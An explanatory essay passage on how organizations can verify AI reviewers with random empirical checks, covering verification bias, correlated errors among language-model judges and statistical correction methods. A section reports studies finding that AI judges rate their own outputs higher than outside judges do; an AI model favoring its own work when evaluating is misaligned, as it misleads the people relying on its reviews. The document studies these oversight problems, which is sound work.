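In early 2025, the US government canceled the main contract for the Demographic and Health Surveys, worth about $237 million. In *Written evidence* to a UK parliamentary committee, Abdel Ghany (2026) says the cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including work already under way in 25 countries. She dates it to January, while Brookings' *An ode to the Demographic and Health Survey program* (2025) dates it to the week of February 24.

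Foreign aid cuts appear to explain the cancellation of the Demographic and Health Surveys contract, so it should not count as displacement by AI. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* describes the cancellation as part of the termination of more than $76.5 billion in awards from the US Agency for International Development. The survey contract was about 0.3% of that total. According to the termination notice, seen by The New York Times and quoted by Pakenham-Walsh in *Effect of US government action on health information (16)*, the program was ending "for the convenience of the U.S. Government". That wording gives no reason specific to the surveys, and nothing in these accounts suggests that officials thought satellite or phone estimates could replace them.

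National statistical offices' interest in AI has grown partly in response to funding cuts. A United Nations task force asked the offices about their funding between May and September 2025. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025) reports that 45 of 65 offices had lost funding since January. The losses affected 181 surveys, of which about one in six were canceled and three in ten delayed. Just over half of the 45 offices were expanding or planned to expand their use of administrative records and other alternatives to surveys, and some mentioned AI as a way to save money. But a third said the cuts had severely damaged their work on innovation, so losing money for surveys may also slow the adoption of AI. Only about half of the offices contacted responded, so the figures may not represent the rest.

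Some household surveys have resumed. Pettersson and colleagues had considered new DHS data unlikely, but the Gates Foundation provided $39 million in July 2025. By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). The program is developing AI tools to process the answers, draft reports and help people search the results. These tools work with data interviewers have already collected. If they make surveys cheaper, they could help countries afford more of them.

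AI estimates could still displace surveys. A donor might decline to restore funding because a satellite map of wealth looks good enough, even though the map does not record how many children have died or which women have access to contraception. The DHS supplied 57% of the data on under-five deaths that the UN used for the least developed countries in its 2024 population estimates. The wealth map would also become less reliable without new surveys. BenYishay estimated in April 2025 that satellite models could make up for the missing surveys for a year or two before the models' accuracy declined rapidly. He gave no measurements of that decline, and researchers would need new surveys to check his estimate.

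## How missing checks conceal the errors they would have found

An organization that stops checking its AI reviewer can no longer see the AI's mistakes, just as researchers without new household surveys cannot see how inaccurate their wealth maps have become. If it cuts only some of its checks, the remaining ones can make the AI look more accurate than it is.

### Checking only what the AI flags

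Suppose the online shop makes 1,000 small page changes in a year, and 100 of them contain a defect that stops some shoppers from ordering. An AI tool reviews every change. The shop runs user tests on the changes the tool flags and launches the rest untested. We again assume that user tests are always right.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and tested | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged and not tested | 20 | 810 | 830 |

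The tool flags 80% of defective changes, a share called its sensitivity. But the shop knows about only 80 defective changes, all of which the tool flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. This is verification bias, the distortion in measured accuracy that occurs when a system's output determines which cases people check.

If a worse tool flagged only 40 of the 100 defective changes, the shop would find only those 40 defects and again measure a sensitivity of 100%. The known defect rate would fall from 8% to 4%, so switching to the worse tool would look like an improvement in the shop's designs.

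The shop tests every flagged change, so it can correctly measure the share that are defective, which is 47%. A manager who sees that more than half of the flags are false alarms may set the tool to flag fewer changes. There will then be fewer false alarms, but nobody will see how many more defects get through.

To learn about the other 830 changes, the shop has to test some of them. If it tests 42 at random, it will find one defect on average, and none about 35% of the time. The standard correction, the Begg–Greenes method, calculates the defect rate separately for flagged and unflagged changes, then applies each rate to all the changes with that verdict. One defect in 42 tests implies about 20 among the 830, which gives the right sensitivity of 80%.

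With so few tests, the estimate is rough. If the shop found two defects, the estimated sensitivity would be 67%. If it found none, the estimate would return to 100%, although as many as 55 missed defects would still be plausible, which would put sensitivity at only 59%.

The correction assumes that, among changes with the same verdict, the tested ones are as likely to be defective as the untested ones. Choosing which changes to test at random makes this true on average. If a designer instead tests the 42 unflagged changes that look most suspicious, she will probably find more defects than a random sample would contain, and the correction will overestimate how many the tool missed. Statisticians can adjust for differences that the shop recorded, such as the size of each change, but not for something only the designer noticed. If nobody tests any unflagged changes, there is no measured defect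 rate to apply to them.

Computer scientists study a broader version of this difficulty, the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. For example, a judge can find out whether a defendant would return to court only by granting bail. Similarly, a shop that drops every page the AI rejects never learns which of them would have worked. If the shop uses its test results to retrain the tool, the training data will include defects the tool already catches but none that it misses.

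Sometimes the missing result turns up later. Doctors don't biopsy women whose mammograms look clear, but researchers in the Swedish screening trial could count the cancers that appeared in these women over the next two years. A shop has no such follow-up for customers who leave without complaining.

### When a second AI makes the same mistakes

An organization could add a second AI reviewer instead of paying for random user tests. If each reviewer misses 10% of defects and their errors are independent, only 1% of defects will get past both. If they miss the same defects, 10% will still get past both.

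Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the defects, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each miss 10% of defects and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, then 3.7% of defects get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

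Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 language models from five families to judge whether statements were true. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false statements. Pairing models from different families helped little. In a version of the test that used the models' internal activity instead of their answers, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the second reviewer's accuracy matters more to a buyer than who made it.

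Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, making the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges of the same ability. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The answers counted as correct were the majority choices of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable.

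Other tests also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

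Many of the models in these tests are now old, and the errors of better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. A pair of more accurate reviewers can still miss fewer defects overall. If each reviewer's miss rate falls from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of defects that both miss falls from 3.7% to 2.6%. But the second reviewer then catches only about half of the defects the first one misses, down from 63%, so it is a less useful check on the first.

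An organization can find some shared errors without ground truth. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. The method cannot find consistent errors, such as when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

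### Whether models favor their own work

A company that uses the same model to write and review its code faces a further risk, because the model may favor its own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds that, in a test with medical questions, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer did not prevent this bias, and revealing the names reduced it by about 8%.

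Models that favor their own outputs may be responding to a familiar style. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), this bias was stronger for outputs that the judge recognized as its own, especially on a coding benchmark. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed stylistic clues by having models judge selections instead of written text. Self-preference disappeared when the models didn't know who had made each selection. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

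A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how often the judge chooses an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counting as self-preference only how much more often it chooses its own. The distinction affects whether replacing the judge with a different model would help, since the new judge might not share the first one's style preferences but could easily make the same mistake on a hard question.

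### Revising work until the AI passes it

So far, the AI has judged each piece of work once. In practice, a team that gets a bad verdict will often revise the work and submit it again.

Suppose 60% of the shop's new checkout pages work, and the tool passes 90% of those that work and 10% of those that don't. If the team submits each page once, 93% of the passed pages work. On the scale of the launch example, a user test of a passed page is then worth 7, less than its price of 15. Now suppose the team edits and resubmits every failed page. In the extreme case, the edits make no difference to shoppers, but each new version gets a fresh verdict with the same chances of passing.

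| Attempts allowed | Broken pages that eventually pass | Passed pages that work | Value of a user test on a passed page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 93% | 7 |
| 5 | 41% | 79% | 21 |
| 20 | 88% | 63% | 37 |

When a page gets five attempts to pass the tool, the user test is worth paying for again, even though the tool's error rates on a single submission haven't changed. A team that still believes 93% of passed pages work will skip the test.

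This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Many revisions help shoppers. If the tool flags a postcode field for having no example, adding one may both clear the warning and make the field easier to fill in. The danger is that other edits will clear the warning without fixing the shoppers' difficulty. An AI agent can produce such edits by trying dozens of versions before a designer has looked at one.

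Revision can also move defects out of the group the shop tests. In the example of 1,000 changes, suppose the shop stops testing flagged changes and instead revises them until they pass. If this repairs 50 of the 80 defective ones, 30 remain defective, along with the 20 that the tool never flagged. The shop has launched fewer defects than if it had ignored the tool, but more than if it had tested the flagged changes and fixed the defects it found. All 1,000 changes have passed the tool's review, and the shop doesn't know that 50 of them are defective.

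To learn how reliable a pass is, the team has to test pages that have been through its usual revisions, because the AI reviewer's accuracy on unrevised pages may not hold for revised ones. User tests can mislead in a similar way if a team repeats a small test until it gets a good result.

### When less effort depletes shared knowledge

A user test of one page can also teach the shop something about its customers in general. The earlier calculation of when a test is worth buying left this benefit out. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when many people no longer have a reason to do work that also produces such shared knowledge.

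In their model, each person needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of her own case, such as a particular patient's condition. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. When she makes an effort, she learns about her case and adds a little to the general knowledge her community will have in the next period. Her addition is so small that she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. The world keeps changing, so general knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it.

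In the basic version, AI gives advice only about individual cases. More accurate advice improves today's decisions but makes effort less worthwhile. As people make less effort, general knowledge shrinks. This makes effort even less worthwhile, because knowing about a particular case is less useful to someone who understands less about the world.

This can end in collapse if the elasticity of effort is above 4, but not if it is below 4. The elasticity is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its return falls by 1%. When general knowledge is already very scarce, halving it reduces the return to effort by about 29% and cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 3, people still make 35% of their former effort. Their effort falls proportionally less than the effort needed, so a small enough stock of knowledge will start to recover. With an elasticity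 of 5, they make only 18% of their former effort, and a small enough stock shrinks toward zero.

When the elasticity is above 4, the accuracy of the AI also has a tipping point. While accuracy is below that point, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a high level of it, but one that starts with too little loses it all. Once accuracy passes that point, every community loses all its general knowledge. When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but without this risk of total loss.

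Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose limiting AI accuracy by adding random noise to its recommendations. Where general knowledge could collapse, a regulator would first suppress the recommendations completely until that knowledge recovers, then permanently cap their accuracy at the level that maximizes long-run welfare. A community that already has enough general knowledge can skip the suppression. Better sharing of human knowledge also makes collapse less likely, and in the basic model it always raises welfare.

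In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort on which collapse depends. They expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licenses and legal liability give them other reasons to make an effort. They also doubt that a cap on AI quality is feasible, because no developer gains by making its product worse.

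The best evidence cited for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Activity there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats or company wikis, so the decline does not prove that they know less.

The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are available to all biologists. In an extension by Acemoglu and colleagues, AI produces some general knowledge by itself. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate advice about individual cases still reduces it.

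In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticizes the assumption that everyone is alike. Real communities include senior specialists whose main work is maintaining shared knowledge, and AI advice about individual cases doesn't remove their reason to do it. Even a few of them would keep general knowledge above zero.

Her criticism is especially relevant to a single company, which can employ such specialists. The shop's product teams do resemble the people in the model, since each team pays for its own tests but all of them benefit from what the tests reveal about shoppers. If teams decide alone, they will probably test too little. But the shop doesn't need to make its AI less accurate, because it can fund tests centrally, require teams to share their findings, and order a test whatever the AI's verdict.

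The shop can also use published research on other sites, so a complete loss of general knowledge is unlikely. The critical elasticity of 4 depends on the model's equations, so a manager can't use it to decide how many tests to keep. The model may be too optimistic for a company in one respect, because it assumes that people know how accurate the AI is, whereas the shop learns this from the same tests that it may stop running.

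### Whether people lose the ability to check

Even if an organization decides to check more, its staff may have become worse at checking. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. A doctor who doesn't notice a polyp won't send it to a pathologist, so the miss won't appear in laboratory results.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such an AI in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

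The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially cancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, which remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other conditions changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to treat more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also questions whether doctors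 with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill within three months, and says they may have changed their habits instead.

Detection with the AI on was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI was introduced. The workload or the mix of patients may therefore have reduced detection for everyone, although the difference could be due to chance.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

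| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly from before the AI was introduced to after it was removed. The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline, and the less experienced doctors gained months of practice in the meantime, which could have hidden one.

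Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study.

If unaided detection does decline while doctors use AI, the usual evaluation of the AI could hide the decline. Budzyń and colleagues note that trials compare colonoscopies with and without AI over the same period. In Poland, that comparison gives detection rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, which looks like a benefit. The researchers could see that unaided detection had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4% only because they also had results from before the AI arrived.

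## How to decide how many checks to keep and get teams to make them

An organization can find out how often its AI is wrong by running empirical checks on a small random sample of cases, and it can use the results to correct the AI's verdicts on thousands of others. The sample size depends on how closely the verdicts match real outcomes and how high an error rate the organization can accept. Teams then have to run those checks, even when an AI verdict gives them a reason to skip them.

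### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few tests

Suppose the shop wants to know what share of its 10,000 product pages work for shoppers, and an AI tool passes 80% of them. With so many pages, the sampling margin of error is less than one percentage point, but it doesn't account for the tool's mistakes.

The shop therefore picks 100 pages at random and runs user tests on them. The tool passed 82 of these pages, but only 70 work, so it overstated the share by 12 points. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, subtract this average error from the AI's overall figure, which gives 80 − 12 = 68%. If a pass or a working page counts as 1 and a fail or a broken page as 0, the general formulas are:

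estimate = (average verdict on the N untested cases) − (average of verdict minus outcome on the n tested cases)

variance of the estimate = Var(verdict)/N + Var(verdict − outcome)/n

When N is large, the first part of the variance almost disappears, so precision depends mainly on how much the tool's errors vary from page to page. If the tool passed 15 broken pages and failed 3 working ones among the 100 tested, the 95% margin of error would be 8.0 points, compared with 9.0 points for the user tests alone.

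The method works with any AI system, but the tested and untested cases must come from the same population. Choosing pages at random ensures this, while testing only flagged pages would bring back verification bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* notes that survey statisticians already used this formula for averages, calling it the "difference estimator". *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a current use in environmental monitoring, where field surveys correct satellite predictions. A donor with a satellite map of wealth could visit a random sample of villages and correct the map's average, but the correction would not show which villages the map had wrong.

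If the AI's verdicts are mostly noise, subtracting the full error can make the estimate worse. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore weights the verdicts, using the tested cases to estimate the best weight. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI. With the best weight and a very large number of verdicts, n tested cases give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − r²) tested cases would without the AI, where r is the correlation between verdict and outcome.

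| Correlation between verdict and outcome | 100 real tests do the work of | Real tests needed to do the work of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 19 |

In the product-page example, the correlation is about 0.55, so combining the 100 user tests with the tool's verdicts gives an estimate about as precise as 142 tests alone would. Running the tool on another million pages would barely improve that precision. Without any user tests, the shop has no estimate of the tool's average error to subtract, so it can't correct the 80% figure however many verdicts it collects.

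A tool with the same accuracy saves fewer tests when defects are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of defective pages and 10% of sound ones. If half of all pages are defective, 100 tests combined with the tool's flags estimate the defect rate as precisely as 278 tests alone. If 10% are defective, they match 164 tests, and if 1% are, only 107. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that AI judges have the greatest advantage over human evaluation alone when the true rate is near one half.

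Small samples are harder to work with because the same few tests have to show both the outcome and how much weight the AI deserves. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that only large samples support the claim in *PPI++* that the method always improves on the tested cases alone. For outcomes that follow a bell curve, they prove that the weighted estimate beats ignoring the AI only if the correlation r is greater than 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of tested cases. That means r must exceed 0.1 with 102 tested cases and 0.58 with five, the usual size of a small user test. They also found that the usual calculation tends to make the margin of error too narrow.

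### Whether digital twins can replace participants

A digital twin here is a language model that predicts how a particular person will answer, based on what that person has said before. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used the formula above to calculate how much such twins could reduce the number of real participants needed. Their main data came from 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini had predicted how these people would behave in classic psychology experiments, and the researchers took 12 comparisons from those experiments, each between two conditions.

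The median correlation between people and their twins was 0.028, and in 10 of the 12 comparisons it was below 0.1. The highest was 0.26, which would make 100 real participants count as 107.

Twins can reproduce an experiment's average result without reducing the number of participants it needs. In an experiment on framing, where people respond differently to the same facts in different words, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their twins. But within each group, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' predictions was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about who would answer above or below the group's average. Shuffling the predictions within each group would not have changed the average. In the comparison with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

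Wang and colleagues also asked whether twins could make up for the missing participants when a study recruited only 90% of the number planned. This requires a correlation of at least 0.32, the square root of 0.1, the missing share. At the original study sizes, the twins never made up the shortfall in 500 simulated attempts for each of the 12 comparisons.

GPT-4.1-mini is an old model, and many of the experiments had little to do with the information the twins had about people. So the researchers ran a second test, on how Democrats and Republicans see each other, with six models that were given each person's party. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, at 0.22. The largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, with a weight based on all the human answers in the source study. When the researchers estimated the weight from smaller samples, as one would in a real study, adding the twins often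 made the results less precise. Newer models came closer to the human averages, but their correlations did not always rise.

These results concern particular twins and questions, so a company should measure the correlation for its own twins and questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers can use the correlation to choose the best mix of real and simulated participants for a given budget. Suppose a real answer costs $10, a simulated one costs 10 cents, and the shop has $10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the best mix is about 945 real people and 4,500 extra simulated answers, which gives the same precision as about 1,190 real people with no simulation. With a correlation of 0.1, the shop should spend the whole budget on real people.

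### How many clean checks are enough

Often an organization only wants to know whether an error rate is below some limit. If n random checks find no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is 5% for 60 checks with no failures, 1% for 300, and 0.1% for 3,000. One failure among 60 checks raises the limit from 5% to about 8%. A team that wants to allow for one failure and still show a rate below 5% should plan 93 checks from the start. If it keeps adding checks until the result looks good, the stated confidence no longer holds.

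A tool can meet the limit and still fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1%, it has a 55% chance of passing all 60 checks. At 4%, still within the limit, the chance is only 9%. The closer the true rate is to the limit, the more checks a team needs to show that the tool meets it.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, work out how fast that number grows. In their setting, one AI writes an answer, and a second AI scores it and suggests revisions. If the score is high enough, the organization releases the answer without human review. Otherwise the AI tries again, and after a set number of attempts a human expert takes over. Before deployment, experts judge a sample of the answers that would have been released. Cho and Sun's method approves only release rules whose error rate is convincingly below the organization's limit.

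The number of expert evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the quality margin, the gap between the true error rate and the limit. Halving the margin requires about four times as many evaluations. In a simulation with a limit of 10%, it took 600 evaluations when the true rate was 5% and 16,300 when it was 9%. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this growth by running the AI more often, because extra runs measure how often answers pass the second AI, not how often they are right.

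They tried the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with a limit of 5% errors. The questions had known answers, which stood in for expert judgments. Simple rules that released an answer after three or five high scores in a row, with a cutoff of 0.90 or 0.95 out of 1, handled 77% to 87% of questions but had error rates of 5.7% to 8.2%. Cho and Sun's method kept errors at about 1.2% but released far less:

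| Expert evaluations before deployment | Average share of questions released without review |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | 11.5% |
| 3,000 | 17.5% |
| 5,000 | 24.2% |

With 1,000 evaluations, the method usually had too little evidence to approve any rule, so people handled every question. More evaluations helped mostly because the method approved the same safe rule more often.

Gathering this evidence takes a lot of expert time. If judging an answer takes an expert as long as handling a question, an organization recovers the time spent on 5,000 evaluations only after about 20,700 further questions. The guarantee holds only while both AI models and the release procedure stay the same, so a company that replaces its models every few months may never recover that time. Accepting a higher error rate would help by widening the margin, but only if the organization can tolerate the additional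 errors.

### Where to place the checks

The shop can learn more from the same number of tests by testing more of the pages on which its AI is unsure. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) give each case a known chance of being checked, which is higher where they expect the AI to make larger errors. They then divide each error they find by that chance. If the shop tests 2% of the pages on which its AI is confident and 20% of the others, each error it finds counts as 50 in the first group and 5 in the second. In Zrnic and Candès's experiments, this approach could save more than 80% of the tests that a simple random sample without AI would need.

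The savings depend on the AI being unsure in the right places. Suppose the tool is confident about 9,000 of the shop's 10,000 pages and unsure about 1,000, and is wrong about 30% of the unsure ones. The shop can afford 500 tests to estimate what share of its pages work. The margin of error depends on how often the confident verdicts are wrong:

| Share of pages tested | Margin if 1% of confident verdicts are wrong | Margin if 10% are wrong |
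|---|---|---|
| 5% of all pages | ±1.7 points | ±3.0 points |
| 3.5% of confident, 18.5% of unsure | ±1.2 points | ±3.2 points |
| 1% of confident, 41% of unsure | ±1.9 points | ±5.9 points |

The moderate plan does much better than even sampling if the tool's confidence is justified and only slightly worse if it isn't. The lopsided plan does worse in both cases, because a single error among the few confident pages tested can change the estimate a lot.

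In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found the same problem in survey data on approval of a presidential candidate. They trained a model on little data to make its confidence unreliable. Surveying mainly the people it was unsure about gave noisier results than surveying people at random, and mixing the two approaches did better than either. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) address this weakness by learning from the data how many checks to make at each level of uncertainty.

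Random checks made regardless of the AI's verdict are therefore worth keeping at some minimum rate, even where the AI seems most reliable. The shop should set this minimum separately for each important type of page. Sixty clean tests spread evenly over ten types give six tests each, and six clean tests are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%. Meeting the 5% limit for every type would take 600 tests, so the shop may have to accept looser limits for less important types.

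The testing rate should also rise with the cost of a mistake. In the launch example, where a wrong choice costs 100 and a test costs 15, a test is worth running when the chance of a wrong choice is above 15%. If a mistake on the payment page costs 1,000, the threshold drops to 1.5%, and the shop should test many payment pages that the tool passes with high confidence. The shop can include these tests in its estimate of the tool's accuracy as long as it records each page's chance of being tested.

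A new AI model or a new kind of page makes the old results less relevant. The shop can first run a new version of the tool on pages whose test results it already knows, which costs almost nothing. This will show whether the new version is obviously worse, but not how it will judge pages unlike the old ones. So the shop also needs new random tests after the change, preferably at a higher rate for the first few weeks. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a correction that works in one population of people may not work in another, and that only new human answers can show whether it does.

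### Getting teams to run the tests

Requiring a minimum share of random tests can cost little. The earlier tool, for example, passes 500 of 800 pages, 90% of which work. Whether the tool passes or fails a page, a user test costs 15 and is worth 10 for the launch decision, so each random test loses 5. Randomly testing 5% of the 800 pages takes 40 tests and loses 200 in total, or 0.25 per page, compared with a net value of 50 per page.

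In return, the shop gets a warning if the tool gets worse. About 25 of the 40 tests will be on passed pages. Suppose the shop investigates whenever six or more of those 25 fail. If 90% of passed pages still work, it will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the share has dropped to 69%, as with the ambitious redesigns, it will notice the drop about 83% of the time. Missing it would cost the shop about 16 for each passed page it launched untested.

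No single team has much reason to pay for this warning, so a central budget should cover the random tests. Testing still delays the launch, so a team with a deadline may resist. If a change is easy to undo, the shop can launch the page first and test it afterward, which still shows whether the tool was right.

The shop should also choose the pages for random tests before anyone sees the AI's verdict. Otherwise a manager who has just read a confident pass will want to cancel the test, and if he does, the remaining sample will no longer be random. The colored-ball experiment by Aycinena and colleagues supports the idea that timing matters, but it didn't test a binding commitment. Committing to test every page would lose the savings from a good tool.

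Somebody also has to notice when a test doesn't happen. In the exam-grading project that Weber and colleagues described, almost every change had a test once a technical block stopped direct changes to the main code. This was one developer's project with no comparison group, but such a block is easy to set up. A shop could have its release software hold each selected page until a named person records a test result or a reason for skipping the test. That person should not be the manager whose deadline depends on the launch.

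Accountability can make people check more carefully, depending on what they have to answer for. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who ran one of the flight-simulator experiments, later found that people made fewer automation-related errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A manager who answers only for launch dates has a reason to check less carefully. One who answers for the number of known defects has a reason not to look for them, so the shop should judge teams by the results of random tests. Too much blame can lead to excessive checking, as with the doctors who send tiny polyps to pathology for fear of lawsuits.

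Some organizations may want reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This keeps the two opinions independent, and disagreements can show where a test would be most useful. It also requires a full human review of every case. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that withholding the AI's view does little harm on difficult cases and saves some time. But the participants already trusted their own findings too much, and committing to an answer first could have made that worse.

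Planted errors can keep reviewers alert and measure how much they miss. The shop could put known faults into some pages, let the AI tool pass them, and count how many its designers catch. The Berlin life-support experiments suggest that experiencing a tool's failures helps people catch later ones, but only failures of the same kind, so the shop should plant both problems the tool fails to flag and bad recommendations. Preparing the faults takes staff time, and someone has to remove every one before launch. The results measure how closely people inspect pages, but they can't replace user tests, which can find problems nobody thought to plant.

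### When the AI is better than the people checking it

Mandatory human review is often wasteful once an AI is more accurate than its reviewers. In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that people using GPT-5.6 Sol would be less accurate than Sol alone. If they are right, paying people to review every answer would add errors.

A user test records whether shoppers can pay, so it can catch an AI's mistake even if the AI is a better judge than every designer on the shop's staff. A pathologist's examination of a polyp or a warehouse stock count can do the same, although these checks have errors of their own.

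An AI judge cannot fully replace empirical checks, particularly when the model it judges is as good as it is. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no correction method can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. Adding such a judge to 100 measured cases is therefore at most as informative as measuring 200. In their experiments, the number of labels needed fell by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

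Without measured cases, a weaker judge can rank better systems lower. Suppose a judge gets 15 of 100 questions wrong and scores other models by whether they agree with its answers. A model that makes the same mistakes scores 100, one that corrects five of them scores 95, and one that gets everything right scores 85. A shop that used an older AI reviewer to choose among newer AI designers could pick the worst one for the same reason. Dorner and colleagues show that even a judge that is right 85% of the time can overstate or understate a system's success rate by up to 15 points.

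Better AI takes fewer checks to verify, because its quality exceeds the required level by a wider margin. In the launch example, the shop can skip user tests on pages the AI passes if more than 85% of them work. Testing 19 of these pages at random and finding that they all work is enough to show this with 95% confidence. A tool whose passed pages work 99% of the time has an 83% chance of getting through all 19 tests. If it does, the shop could stop routine testing of those pages and keep only the random floor until it changes the tool or starts designing a different kind of page.
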